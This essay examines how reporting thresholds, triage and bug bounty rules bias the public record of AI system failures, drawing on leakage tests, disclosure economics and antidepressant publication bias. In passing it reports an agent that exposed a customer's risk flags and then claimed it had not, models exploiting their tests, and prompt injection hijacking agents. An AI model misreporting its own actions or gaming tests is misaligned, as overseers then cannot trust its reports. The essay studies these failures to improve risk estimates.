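# How selection criteria for reported findings distort the picture of AI system risk

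## From a failure to a published finding

Most of what outsiders know about how AI systems fail comes from findings, which are recorded observations that a system failed or could fail, together with the evidence. Companies, testers and database editors keep some findings and drop others, partly by written rules and partly by habit. Regulators, researchers and customers then judge the risk from the findings that remain. If this selection favours some kinds of failure, they will misjudge the risk. They may underestimate it because rare or hard-to-notice failures never appear, or overestimate it because testers often look for the cases in which a system does worst.

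### One leak, step by step

A hypothetical office assistant can read its user's email, files and calendar and send messages on the user's behalf. It is called an agent because it acts through software tools as well as answering questions. The user asks it to arrange a second meeting with a supplier and to send everyone a summary of the first. The agent does this correctly nineteen times out of twenty, but the other time it includes in the summary a private note about whether to sue the supplier.

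The one-in-twenty rate is hypothetical, but the task comes from a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, reported in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave three agents twelve routine jobs, with no attacker involved, and none of the agents completed all of them both correctly and safely.

Someone has to see the leak before anyone can report it, and a single test run has a 5% chance of producing it. Baek and colleagues ran each scenario ten times per model, but a tester with ten runs would still miss a one-in-twenty leak 60% of the time. On the same six scenarios, their most careful model met every safety criterion in 60 out of 60 runs at one institute and 59 out of 60 at the other. The difference may be due to the institutes' separately built test environments, or to luck, since a model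 that fails once in sixty runs on average will produce a clean set of sixty about 36% of the time. Repeated runs also revealed more leaks in *AgentCIScope*, where Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran twelve agents on 936 office tasks, five times each. The share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points between the first run and the fifth. Ordinary use involves far more runs than any test. If ten thousand people each give the hypothetical agent this job once a day, it leaks about 500 times a day.

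Someone then has to notice the failure. The user sees a message that the summary has gone out, and the supplier has little reason to mention what it has just learned. A colleague who later finds the note about the lawsuit in the sent folder may well assume the user pasted it in. The agent's own account may not reveal the failure either. In one of the runs that Baek and colleagues describe, an agent handling a refund showed a customer the internal risk flags on their file, then reported that it had not revealed them.

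Suppose the user spots the leak and reports it to the developer. The developer first sorts incoming reports, a step called triage, to decide which ones get a full review. An engineer who reruns the task five times will see nothing wrong 77% of the time, and could reasonably close the report. This is a general problem with agents. According to *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), variation from run to run makes failures in live systems intermittent and hard to trace to a cause.

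If the report is judged valid, an author still has to pick it for a paper or a company document, where space is limited and other failures may be more dramatic or more instructive for engineers. Someone then has to clear the text, and lawyers or security staff may ask for redaction, the removal of material before publication. Baek and colleagues call their models only A, B and C, so readers learn that large commercial models mishandled data but not which companies made them.

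Finally, readers have to decide what the finding is evidence of. One published leak, with no count of the runs behind it, is consistent with a system that leaks every day and with one that leaked once. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, warns that the cases in one well-known set, in which models exploited their tests, are real but "not prevalence estimates".

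*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar path into incident databases. People have to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and get the record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definitions. The paper points out that the biases at these stages multiply. There are five steps between the leak and its publication. If one failure class (a group of failures that share a cause or form) had a 50% chance of passing each step, about 3% of its failures would get through. If another class had a 90% chance at each step, 59% would get through, and it would look about nineteen times as common as the first even if the two were equally frequent. The chance that a failure of a given class ends up in the public record is its inclusion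 probability, and much of what follows depends on how widely it varies.

### Where findings appear

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reports of faults that meet its rules. Software companies have long run such programmes for security holes, and in March 2026 OpenAI opened a public one for safety and abuse risks in its AI products (OpenAI, 2026).

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to learn how it fails. Red teams disclose their findings in papers, in blog posts and at public events. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, for instance, 495 people spent two days attacking an open language model. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise from the judges' point of view.

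A system card, or model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. Ulurmak and Kurban treat a card as a reliable source for which tests the developer says it ran, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another. Outside reviews come closer to such evidence. In these reviews, people the developer does not employ, such as the staff of the two institutes above, test a system or check the developer's claims. Their access limits what they can find, and the terms they agreed to may limit what they can publish.

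Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI systems in use, mostly from news coverage. When Mengesha and colleagues counted in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, and 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that such databases contain only what someone reported publicly or chose to submit, while outsiders cannot examine developers' internal records. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), the reliance on news also overrepresents large, English-speaking AI companies. The EU and California have laws that require companies to report incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues describe them as narrow, and neither obliges the authorities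 to publish the reports.

### Confident, legible, instructive

Each of these channels has a reporting threshold, a condition that a finding must meet before anyone accepts, counts or publishes it. The wording differs a good deal, but most thresholds require some combination of three qualities.

A finding is confident if others can reproduce it or if statistics support it. This criterion most obviously excludes the one-in-twenty leak. Someone who runs the agent twenty times and sees one leak can conclude, at the usual 95% confidence level, only that the true rate is between about 0.1% and 25%. OpenAI's bounty covers leaks of user data caused by prompt injection (text planted by a third party that makes a model act against its user), but only if the behaviour recurs at least half the time. A planted text that worked once in twenty attempts would succeed a tenth as often as the bounty requires,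 but it could still cause many leaks if an attacker sent it to thousands of people.

A finding is legible if other people can recognise it as a failure of an AI system. Slow-building emotional dependence tends not to meet this criterion. A teenager may come to rely on a chatbot over many months without any single message that a parent or journalist could identify as a failure. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges that such harms rarely produce a distinct event to report and that its data probably undercount them.

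How clear-cut a failure is also affects whether it goes into a test. Guo and colleagues had a language model judge each possible disclosure in three roles: someone strict about privacy, a pragmatist and someone unconcerned about privacy. They counted information as protected only if all three roles agreed that sharing it would be wrong, so the test left out disclosures that sensible people disagree about. That makes the results easier to defend. They also kept only tasks on which a trial agent had already leaked information. Single-run leak rates on the final set ranged from 32.5% to 94.4%. These rates help compare agents under pressure, but they are probably well above what ordinary office work would show.

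A finding is instructive if it is new, fixable or a good illustration of something. This criterion tends to exclude familiar failures. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid, and another rewording of an old one teaches engineers little, however well it works. At DEF CON, the most common reason for rejecting a report was that it gave an example of a known failure mode without showing a systematic flaw. Bounty programs also consider fixability. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's top reward of $7,500 goes to severe and consistently reproducible problems submitted with a clear set of recommended remedies.

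Journalists apply a version of the same criterion. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that databases built on news favour novel, emotive or human-interest incidents over technical ones. In a discussion of insurance, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that each incident may attract less press coverage as AI systems become routine. A type of failure could then appear less often in these databases even as it becomes more common.

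### Why programmes have thresholds

Thresholds are still reasonable, most obviously because there are few reviewers. McGregor and colleagues received 200 reports in two days and describe assessing each one as a "mini-peer review". They ran quick checks first, sent most reports back at that stage, and fully reviewed only those that passed.

False alarms make the shortage worse. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, began paying outsiders for vulnerability reports in 2019. According to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), only about 5% of the reports they received in the first half of 2025 described genuine vulnerabilities, and about a fifth of all submissions were AI-generated junk. In October 2026, Google stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed reviewers, according to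 *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) notes that the company had complained in March about reports of low-impact issues and nonexistent bugs. A programme with no threshold can end up accepting no reports, which is worse for the public record than having a strict threshold.

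Legal risk affects both the people who find failures and the developers. People who probe a system without permission may risk prosecution, and McGregor and colleagues say that security researchers and companies took decades to build a working relationship in which finders have some protection. A programme's rules tell finders what they are permitted to do. A failure that a developer admits may later be cited in a lawsuit. Families have already sued over suicides that they blame partly on chatbots without adequate safeguards, so a company's lawyers have reason to read a draft closely.

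Publishing a full account of a working attack is also dangerous because readers can repeat it, at least until the developer fixes the fault. OpenAI leaves jailbreaks out of its public safety bounty and handles some of the more dangerous subjects, such as biological risks, in private campaigns that researchers apply to join. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their method to extract private data, and they release their task generator for research purposes only. Of the reasons for withholding findings, this seems the hardest to argue with, but it means the public may hear least about some of the failures that could do the most harm.

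### Missing at random and missing not at random

Whether a threshold distorts the picture depends on how the findings it removes differ from those it keeps. Statisticians describe this with confusing terms, which Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) explain using medical records in *The difference between missing completely at random and missing at random*.

Data are missing completely at random when the missing data are a random subset of all the data. If incident databases lost nine in ten failures at random, their totals would be far too low, but the proportions of password leaks, bad medical advice and so on would stay about right. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* states that analyses using only complete records are unbiased only if the data are missing in this way.

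Data are missing at random, in the technical sense, when other recorded facts fully explain the pattern of gaps. For example, doctors measure blood pressure less often in young, healthy patients, so the average of the recorded readings is too high. But doctors know every patient's age and medical history, so an analyst can correct the average if, among patients of similar age and history, the gaps are unrelated to blood pressure. An AI incident database would be similar if it missed a larger share of incidents in some countries than in others, for reasons unrelated to the type of failure. Its mix of failure types could still be wrong, because people in different countries use AI for different things, but an analyst could correct it by reweighting.

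Data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is absent depends on the value itself, even among otherwise similar cases. In Bhaskaran and Smeeth's example, doctors are more likely to weigh a patient and record the result if the patient looks overweight, so patients with no recorded weight tend to be lighter than others of the same age and medical history.

The three criteria produce gaps of this last kind. The one-in-twenty leak is absent because it happens once in twenty runs, and emotional dependence is absent because it builds slowly. In both cases, the property an analyst would want to measure keeps the failure out of the record. An unreported AI failure also has no file at all, whereas a patient whose blood pressure nobody took still has one that gives their age. Even the milder correction, by country, therefore needs a denominator from another source, such as the number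 of trials, users or conversations from which the reported failures came.

Bhaskaran and Smeeth warn that nobody can tell from a dataset alone which kind of gap it has, because the answer depends on values that nobody recorded. An analyst has to argue from knowledge of how the data were recorded. For AI findings, some of that knowledge is public, since bounties and databases often publish their rules. If a rule requires 50% reproducibility, readers can at least expect leaks that reproduce less than half the time to be missing.

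## How selection changes a risk estimate

For any failure class, the number of failures that reach the public record equals the number that happened multiplied by the class's inclusion probability. The inclusion probability is the product of the pass rates at each step along the way:

reported count = true count × inclusion probability

inclusion probability = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the share of failures that get past the first step, p₂ is the share of those that also get past the second, and so on.

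### A worked example

Suppose two classes of failure each occur 1,000 times in a year and must pass four filters: detection, triage, selection for publication and clearance. Class A failures are sudden and easy to repeat, and 90% of those that reach each filter pass it. Class B failures build slowly or recur unpredictably, and only half of those that reach each filter pass.

In an example with 1,000 failures in each of two classes, each of four filters lets through 90% of class A failures and 50% of class B failures. About 656 class A failures (0.9⁴ = 0.656) and 63 class B failures (0.5⁴ = 0.0625) get through all four, so class B makes up 9% of reported failures but half of all failures. If each class B failure also does five times as much harm as a class A failure, class B causes 83% of all the harm but only 32% of the harm from reported failures.

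| | Class A | Class B | Class B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that happened | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Failures in the public record | 656 | 63 | 9% |
| Harm that happened (units) | 1,000 | 5,000 | 83% |
| Harm in the public record (units) | 656 | 313 | 32% |

The public record in this example contains 36% of the failures and 16% of the harm. This can happen without anyone behaving badly, since a triage team that accepts half of the reports about a hard-to-reproduce problem could fairly call itself open-minded. Fixing one filter doesn't help much. If the triage team accepted 90% of class B reports, the number published would rise from 63 to 113, still only 15% of the total.

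Average pass rates can also hide wide variation within a class. Suppose half of the class B failures pass each filter 90% of the time and the other half only 10%. The average at the first filter is still 50%, but about 328 failures now get through all the filters, almost all of them from the half that passes easily. Staff at the later filters would mostly see these failures and accept most of them, so the process would seem lenient to them.

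Dividing each published count by its inclusion probability would recover the true counts, and some statistical corrections use this idea, but they need good estimates of the pass rates. If an analyst estimated class B's pass rate at 0.6 per filter when it was really 0.5, the corrected count would be about 480 failures, less than half the true number.

### Severity cut-offs

Many reporting programmes accept only failures above some level of severity. Suppose a system has 1,000 failures in a year, of which 900 cause one unit of harm, 90 cause ten units and 10 cause a hundred. The total harm is 2,800 units, or 2.8 per failure. If a programme accepts only failures that cause at least ten units, it will record 100 failures and 1,900 units of harm, or 19 per failure. The cut-off leaves out about a third of the harm and makes the average failure look nearly seven times as harmful.

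This can make the risk look too high or too low, depending on how a reader uses the figures. A regulator who adds up the harm in the database will get 1,900 units, which is too low. An insurer who multiplies the average of 19 by a separate, accurate estimate of 1,000 failures a year will get 19,000, which is far too high. The 900 smallest failures together do as much harm as the 90 in the middle, so leaving them out could make a system with frequent minor failures look much safer than it is.

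### Changes in effort

The number of reported failures can rise because people look harder for them. If the developer in the worked example hired more staff, and the share of class B failures that anyone noticed rose from 50% to 75%, the number published would rise by 50%, from 63 to 94, even though the product had not changed.

This problem also affects attempts to measure trends. An appendix to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use between 2023 and 2025. Its incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's published figures on misuse of their products. Its usage index combines numbers of users, messages, business spending and the amount of text processed. Incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80% over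 the period. The ratio also fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two of the data sources.

This is consistent with AI becoming more reliable. But the ratio would fall just as far if the true failure rate stayed constant and the inclusion probability dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level. The authors acknowledge a similar possibility in the appendix, where they suspect that growing underreporting heavily outweighs the extra reports that more public attention to AI brings in. The companies' own figures also depend on detection, since a company that invests more in it will find more violations. A single administrative decision can also dominate these figures. In 2024 OpenAI dropped a feature that made shared conversations discoverable and removed the links in bulk, which accounted for over 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year. The authors excluded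 these removals. They describe their overall conclusion as "directional but not definitive", which seems right. The result provides little evidence about how often business systems fail, since companies have reputational reasons not to disclose that.

### When estimates come out too high

Rewards for dramatic findings can push risk estimates up even if every finding is accurate. Economists call a version of this problem in auctions the winner's curse. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, explains that a company bidding for an oil tract is more likely to win when it has overestimated the oil. So bidders whose estimates are right on average will have overestimated the tracts they win.

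Red teams can make the same mistake. Suppose a tester tries twenty attacks ten times each, and each attack has a true success rate of 10%. There is a 77% chance that at least one attack will succeed three or more times. If the tester writes up only the most successful attack, readers will probably see a success rate of 30% or higher.

The number of attempts matters too. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts, so a paper could truthfully report either figure as the success rate. In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban did not treat a high attack success rate as stronger evidence when the number of attempts was unclear.

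Some failures also enter the record several times. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the complaints OpenAI counts under the EU's Digital Services Act may include several users' reports of one incident. Company figures mix harms that occurred with harms the company prevented, for instance by banning an account. A conspicuous class's share of the recorded failures can be too high even when the total is too low. In the worked example, Class A is half of all failures but 91% of the published ones, so a customer who divided a safety budget according to the public record would overspend on Class A.

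### Why silence is hard to interpret

The pass rates so far have been fixed. In practice, developers choose which of their own findings to publish, and readers can draw conclusions from what is missing. In 1981, Milgrom and the economist Sanford Grossman each published essentially the same argument that such conclusions should lead to full disclosure.

In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can withhold any of them but cannot lie about them, because the buyer can check. Milgrom proves that the salesman will disclose everything relevant to the purchase if disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something.

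Suppose five AI developers have tested their models and each received a different safety grade, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Everyone knows that all five have a grade. If customers assumed that a silent developer had an average grade of 3, the developers with a 4 or a 5 would publish. Customers would then realise that the silent developers had a 1, 2 or 3, an average of 2, so the developer with a 3 would publish. The average for the remaining two would be 1.5, so the developer with a 2 would publish. Only the developer with a 1 would have no reason to publish, and customers could work out its grade anyway.

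People don't reliably reason this way. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 324 people play a similar game. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or keep quiet, and a receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. About 95% of senders with a 4 or a 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. This raised their earnings, because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Over 45 rounds, behaviour reached the predicted outcome only in the version where players learned the true number after every round, which is feedback that readers of AI safety reports almost never get.

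The argument also fails, even for perfectly rational readers, if they don't know whether the evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this kind of uncertainty to explain why managers sometimes withhold earnings forecasts. In the safety grade example, suppose there are many developers, each grade is equally common, and only half of the developers ran the test, but customers can't tell which half. A silent developer may have an untested model of average quality, and customers' best estimate of its grade is about 2.6. Developers that received a 1 or a 2 therefore do better by withholding their grades. They make up 29% of the silent group, and customers can't identify them. If customers knew that 90% of developers had run the test, their estimate for a silent developer would drop to about 1.7, and only developers with a 1 would withhold their grades.

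Dye's case fits AI developers better in most respects. Outsiders can safely assume that a company with millions of users has seen its product fail, but they usually can't tell whether it has measured how often its agent leaks private notes or how many users have become dependent on its chatbot. If the company doesn't report these figures, the results could have been bad, or it could have never measured them. Milgrom's case fits better when everyone knows that a result exists, for example if a developer has published its score on a standard test for every previous model and omits it for the latest one.

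Readers also have limited time. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of the salesman's many pieces of data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer would assume that everything unreported is no better than the weakest item reported. Few readers of a long safety document are likely to make that assumption.

Making disclosure compulsory can discourage developers from looking for risks. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) uses a model to show that firms gather more information when they can keep bad results to themselves. Testing is worth less to a firm that must disclose what it finds, so the firm tests less. The paper finds that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A regulator could also order the tests, but it may not know enough to choose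 them well. For example, US rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier.

*Damages and Materiality* (2024) discusses a later result of Dye's in which higher damages for non-disclosure lead to less disclosure. The usual explanation is that damages act as a kind of insurance. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a silent seller's product, which makes silence more attractive. The paper also discusses a model by Schantl and Wagenhofer in which sellers who fear for their reputation disclose good news and very bad news but hide what lies between. If AI developers behaved like these sellers, the public would hear about their worst failures but not about the moderately bad ones.

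These models assume that a firm wants to look safe. AI developers may also gain from looking dangerous, since a system that can do serious damage is a capable one. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a model in which such a warning helps defenders but may also prompt a rival to speed up its research. A laboratory with no evidence of danger can only stay silent, as in Dye's case.

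In Ding's model, advanced laboratories withhold findings more often because they lose more when a rival speeds up. Suppose advanced laboratories make 60% of the dangerous findings, and a rival will speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory. If the reward for reporting is moderate, advanced laboratories withhold just enough findings to bring their share of the warnings down to 50%. A higher reward leads to more warnings and more racing, but the share stays at 50%, so an observer who tracks that share would miss the change. Developers also publish capability results alongside real warnings. Ding's model leaves these results out, and they probably weaken the effect in practice. The model still suggests that public warnings may underrepresent the most capable systems.

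### What happened with antidepressants

Researchers usually can't measure how much selection has distorted a body of evidence, because they don't have the unreported results. Antidepressant trials are an exception, because a company seeking approval for a drug in the United States must report all of its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency receives the plan for each trial before it starts, so the company can't later hide the trial or change what it was meant to measure.

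*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 drugs with the matching journal articles. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that suggested the drug had worked, and 3 were published as negative. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, compared with 38 of 74 (51%) in the FDA's files.

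The drugs also looked more effective than they were. Their average benefit over placebo, on a standardised scale, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the journal figure was 32% higher. For individual drugs, the journal figure was between 11% and 69% higher.

In these figures, a positive trial had a 97% chance of appearing as positive, and a negative trial had an 8% chance of appearing as negative. The first chance is about twelve times the second, a slightly larger ratio than the one between classes A and B in the worked example. The simple formula doesn't account for the eleven negative trials that appeared as positive and added to the apparent number of successes. The equivalent for AI would be a leak that a developer recorded as a user's mistake.

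*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* follows a larger set of 105 trials through three filters. Journals published all but one of the 53 positive trials, compared with 25 of the 52 negative ones. Ten of those 25 became positive in print because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or changed which outcome counted as the main one. Five more had abstracts that described the treatment as effective. Ten of the 52 negative trials (19%) therefore had plainly negative articles. Each filter let through roughly half to two-thirds of the negative trials that reached it.

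Most of the missing trials were published in some form. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* reports that only nine of the original 74 trials were completely unpublished. Many others appeared only in articles that combined several trials, usually to answer a different question. One trial of the drug duloxetine appeared in 44 such articles. Likewise, a failure can be included in many published AI statistics without readers being able to see it.

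The problem is common in medicine, but it can shrink. *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples in 40 conditions. In an update with the same title as the 2008 study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants and found that journals had reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, up from 11% for the older drugs. The inflation fell from 0.10 to 0.05 on the standardised scale, and disappeared when they counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They credit much of the improvement to rules that made companies register trials in advance and report the results, but note that lawsuits and publicity may also have helped.

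The antidepressant studies are good evidence that selection can badly mislead careful readers, even when most of the articles report real data. They also show why a full record matters, since nobody could have discovered the ten altered trials from the journals alone.

The 32% figure does not apply to AI, because it depends on how often these particular drugs failed in trials and how journals and companies treated those failures. The direction of the bias may also differ. Drug companies wanted to publish successes, while bug bounties and incident databases collect failures, which could make AI look more dangerous than it is. A developer's own safety report is a closer match to the drug trials, since the developer gains if its product looks good. The trials also mainly tested whether the drugs worked, whereas AI failures are more like side effects. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues mention earlier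 work which found that articles on the older drugs often reported serious side effects incompletely.

The biggest difference is that a drug trial is a large, planned event with a known number of patients, while an AI developer can run thousands of small tests in a week. Most failures in ordinary use happen outside any test, so even a regulator that received every test plan in advance, as the FDA does, would have no list of those failures.

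## What AI bug bounties accept and exclude

Bug bounties are the easiest of the filters to study because companies publish the rules for which reports earn money. Outsiders can use these rules to see which failures will be missing from the paid findings. Most of the rules come from software security, where companies pay people to show how an attacker could harm a victim. They are much less suited to AI failures that happen without an attacker.

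### The current rules

OpenAI's safety bounty runs alongside an older one for security holes. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate Google programme for AI faults, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes its scope. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, covers the consumer versions of its Copilot assistant. Anthropic's May 2026 policy limits its public bounty to infrastructure and code. HackerOne, which hosts bounties for other firms, advises them on scope and pay in its guide, *AI Bug Bounty*.

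| Programme | Pays for | Leaves out | What a report must show | Pay | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty (March 2026) | Harmful actions by agents; leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information; ways around account controls | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses with no demonstrable harm | Material harm, consistent reproduction (at least 50% for hijacked agents) and a clear fix | Up to $7,500 | The rules; the launch announcement promises no results |
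| Google AI programme (October 2025) | Attacks that alter a victim's data, leak sensitive information or steal model parameters | Jailbreaks, alignment issues and other content problems | A security or abuse effect; pay varies with the effect and the product | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 for outstanding reports | Totals, and details of some high-impact reports |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty (April 2026) | Security vulnerabilities that affect customers | Effects on the attacker alone; patterns under broad mitigation; content problems | Moderate severity or above, on the latest version | $250 to $30,000 | Company-wide totals |
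| Anthropic public bounty (May 2026) | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations | Reproducible steps and a working demonstration | $100 for some minor cases; the policy gives no other amounts | Whatever finders publish after Anthropic's written confirmation |
| HackerOne advice to clients | Security faults and chosen safety problems | Harmless hallucinations, irrelevant outputs, bias without security impact | Severity levels with concrete examples | Suggested minimums from $200 (low) to $5,000 (critical) | No advice on this |

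The $30,000 figure for Google comes from TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

### Unreliable failures

OpenAI's bug bounty requires attacks in which planted text hijacks someone else's agent to work at least 50% of the time. The launch announcement doesn't specify how many attempts to test, so a finder whose attack succeeds three times in five can't be sure it will meet the threshold when a reviewer tries it.

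The test for other faults is vaguer. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* describes more detailed rules, which require every issue to be consistently reproducible. Anthropic pays nothing for a report without enough detail for its staff to reproduce the problem.

Microsoft requires a fault to recur on the latest version of the product. A failure that affected users for months may therefore stop qualifying after an update, and someone who finds a fault in an online service usually can't demonstrate it on the old version. HackerOne recommends that clients freeze non-critical updates during a bounty so that researchers don't have to test a product that keeps changing.

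There are good engineering reasons to require a reliable demonstration. According to OpenAI, as reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, it isolates the bug and shows when an attacker can exploit it. Engineers also need some way to check that a fix worked. But conventional software mostly gives the same result for the same input, and a language model often doesn't, so a requirement that excludes few bugs from a conventional bounty can exclude a whole class of failures from an AI bounty.

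### False statements

Google's 2023 criteria excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) if they happened "in your own session". This is easy to defend for jailbreaks, because someone who tricks a chatbot into writing an insult that only they read has attacked nobody. The same criteria accepted hidden instructions that changed a victim's account, because one person was harming another.

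This reasoning doesn't fit hallucinations well, because a user who asks an ordinary question and gets a false answer did nothing to cause it and may act on it. The criteria also excluded incorrect output with no "compelling attack scenario or feasible path to Google or user harm". A dangerous medical answer might have been accepted under that rule alone, but the first exclusion already ruled it out.

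Google excluded content problems from the new programme it opened in 2025. According to SecurityWeek, the company does not consider a bounty the right format for them. Kotsovinos and Flynn's reasons are that the feedback function inside each product records the model version and the user's context, which safety staff need for a diagnosis, and that the remedy is long-term training of the whole model. This seems right as far as it goes, since a screenshot of one wrong answer doesn't give an engineer much to work with.

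SecurityWeek also lists prompt injection among Google's exclusions, although the programme pays for attacks that leak a victim's data. Presumably an injection that leaks such data still qualifies, and the exclusion covers injections that only change what the model writes.

HackerOne counts hallucinations among AI safety problems but suggests that clients exclude "harmless" ones. It can be hard to tell in advance which those are, because a hallucination's harm can depend on how someone uses it, as when a lawyer cites a court case that a chatbot invented.

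### Harm without an attacker

Microsoft does not normally pay for prompt injections that have no security impact on "users other than the attacker". The purpose is clearer in the 2024 rules, which excluded injections whose output only the attacker could see. Anyone can get a chatbot to misbehave in a private chat, and a company that paid for each example would soon run out of money or reviewers. Microsoft applies the same exclusion to the business version of Copilot.

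The rule works when the attacker and the victim are different people. A distressed user who gets a chatbot to describe methods of self-harm is both attacker and victim. Someone who extracts instructions for a weapon endangers people who may never have used Copilot. Both cases would probably count as content problems, which the programme excludes anyway.

Several conditions may together exclude the leak from the hypothetical office assistant, which sends a supplier a private note about a possible lawsuit. OpenAI accepts reports of harmful actions by its agents beyond those it lists if they indicate "plausible and material harm", and revealing a plan to sue seems to meet that standard. But the rules that ITPro describes also require a flaw that an attacker can abuse, and nobody attacked the office assistant. The leak also recurs only once in twenty runs, and the user who found it would struggle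 to recommend a fix. Google pays for leaks of sensitive information that the user did not approve, but lists them as attacks.

Companies also assign some risks to the user. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which it edits files without asking each time, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic considers whoever turned the mode on responsible for that risk. Microsoft excludes faults that depend on a user's configuration or on "extensive or unlikely user actions". Security teams have to set some limit of this kind, but many people will turn on a convenient setting without considering the consequences.

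### Faults with no discrete fix

Under its rules, OpenAI will consider a flaw that fits none of its categories, case by case, if the flaw opens a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". If an agent sends emails without asking for confirmation, for example, the developer can add a confirmation step. The path to harm may be just as direct when a chatbot gradually encourages a lonely teenager to depend on it, but the remedy could involve changes to the model's training, its memory, the product's design and the company's commercial goals, which no outsider can set out in a bug report.

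OpenAI's stated reason for its exclusions, quoted by ITPro, is that it wants to reward bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". This is a sensible way to spend a bounty budget, but it means that the paid findings underrepresent problems that are hard to fix, which are likely to stay in the product longest.

Microsoft also excludes patterns for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Another example of an attack adds little if a team is already working on a fix for the whole type. Anthropic has a similar policy for one type of fault, in which Claude Code runs commands without asking for permission when it should. It still welcomes these reports, but will probably close them as duplicates if its repair project would fix the problem. Readers can allow for this gap because Anthropic names the affected type, whereas Microsoft's terms don't list the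 excluded patterns.

Companies are most likely to start a broad repair when a type of fault is common or serious. Paid reports of that type may then fall well before the repair is finished, so it would be a mistake to read the fall as progress.

Rules on duplicates have a milder version of this effect. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a problem, and pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. If 300 people independently run into the same fault, it pays once. Bounty counts are therefore closer to a count of distinct causes than of failures, which is useful for engineers but gives little idea of how often users are harmed.

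### What the rewards favour

Rewards influence what people look for. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its security rewards, and critical flaws in core products can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The limit for exceptional flaws is still $100,000, but bonuses can bring the total to $172,000, Pogorelec reports. That is about 23 times the top safety reward of $7,500 reported in SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. A skilled finder who could do either kind of work has a strong financial reason to look for security flaws rather than safety problems.

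Microsoft's rewards have moved in the same direction. In late 2024 it offered up to $30,000 for "inference manipulation", its category for attacks that manipulate a model's responses. The current maximum is $8,000, while a conventional code injection flaw in Copilot can earn $30,000. But in February 2025 Microsoft began paying for moderately severe faults, which had previously earned nothing, so more AI faults now qualify for smaller sums.

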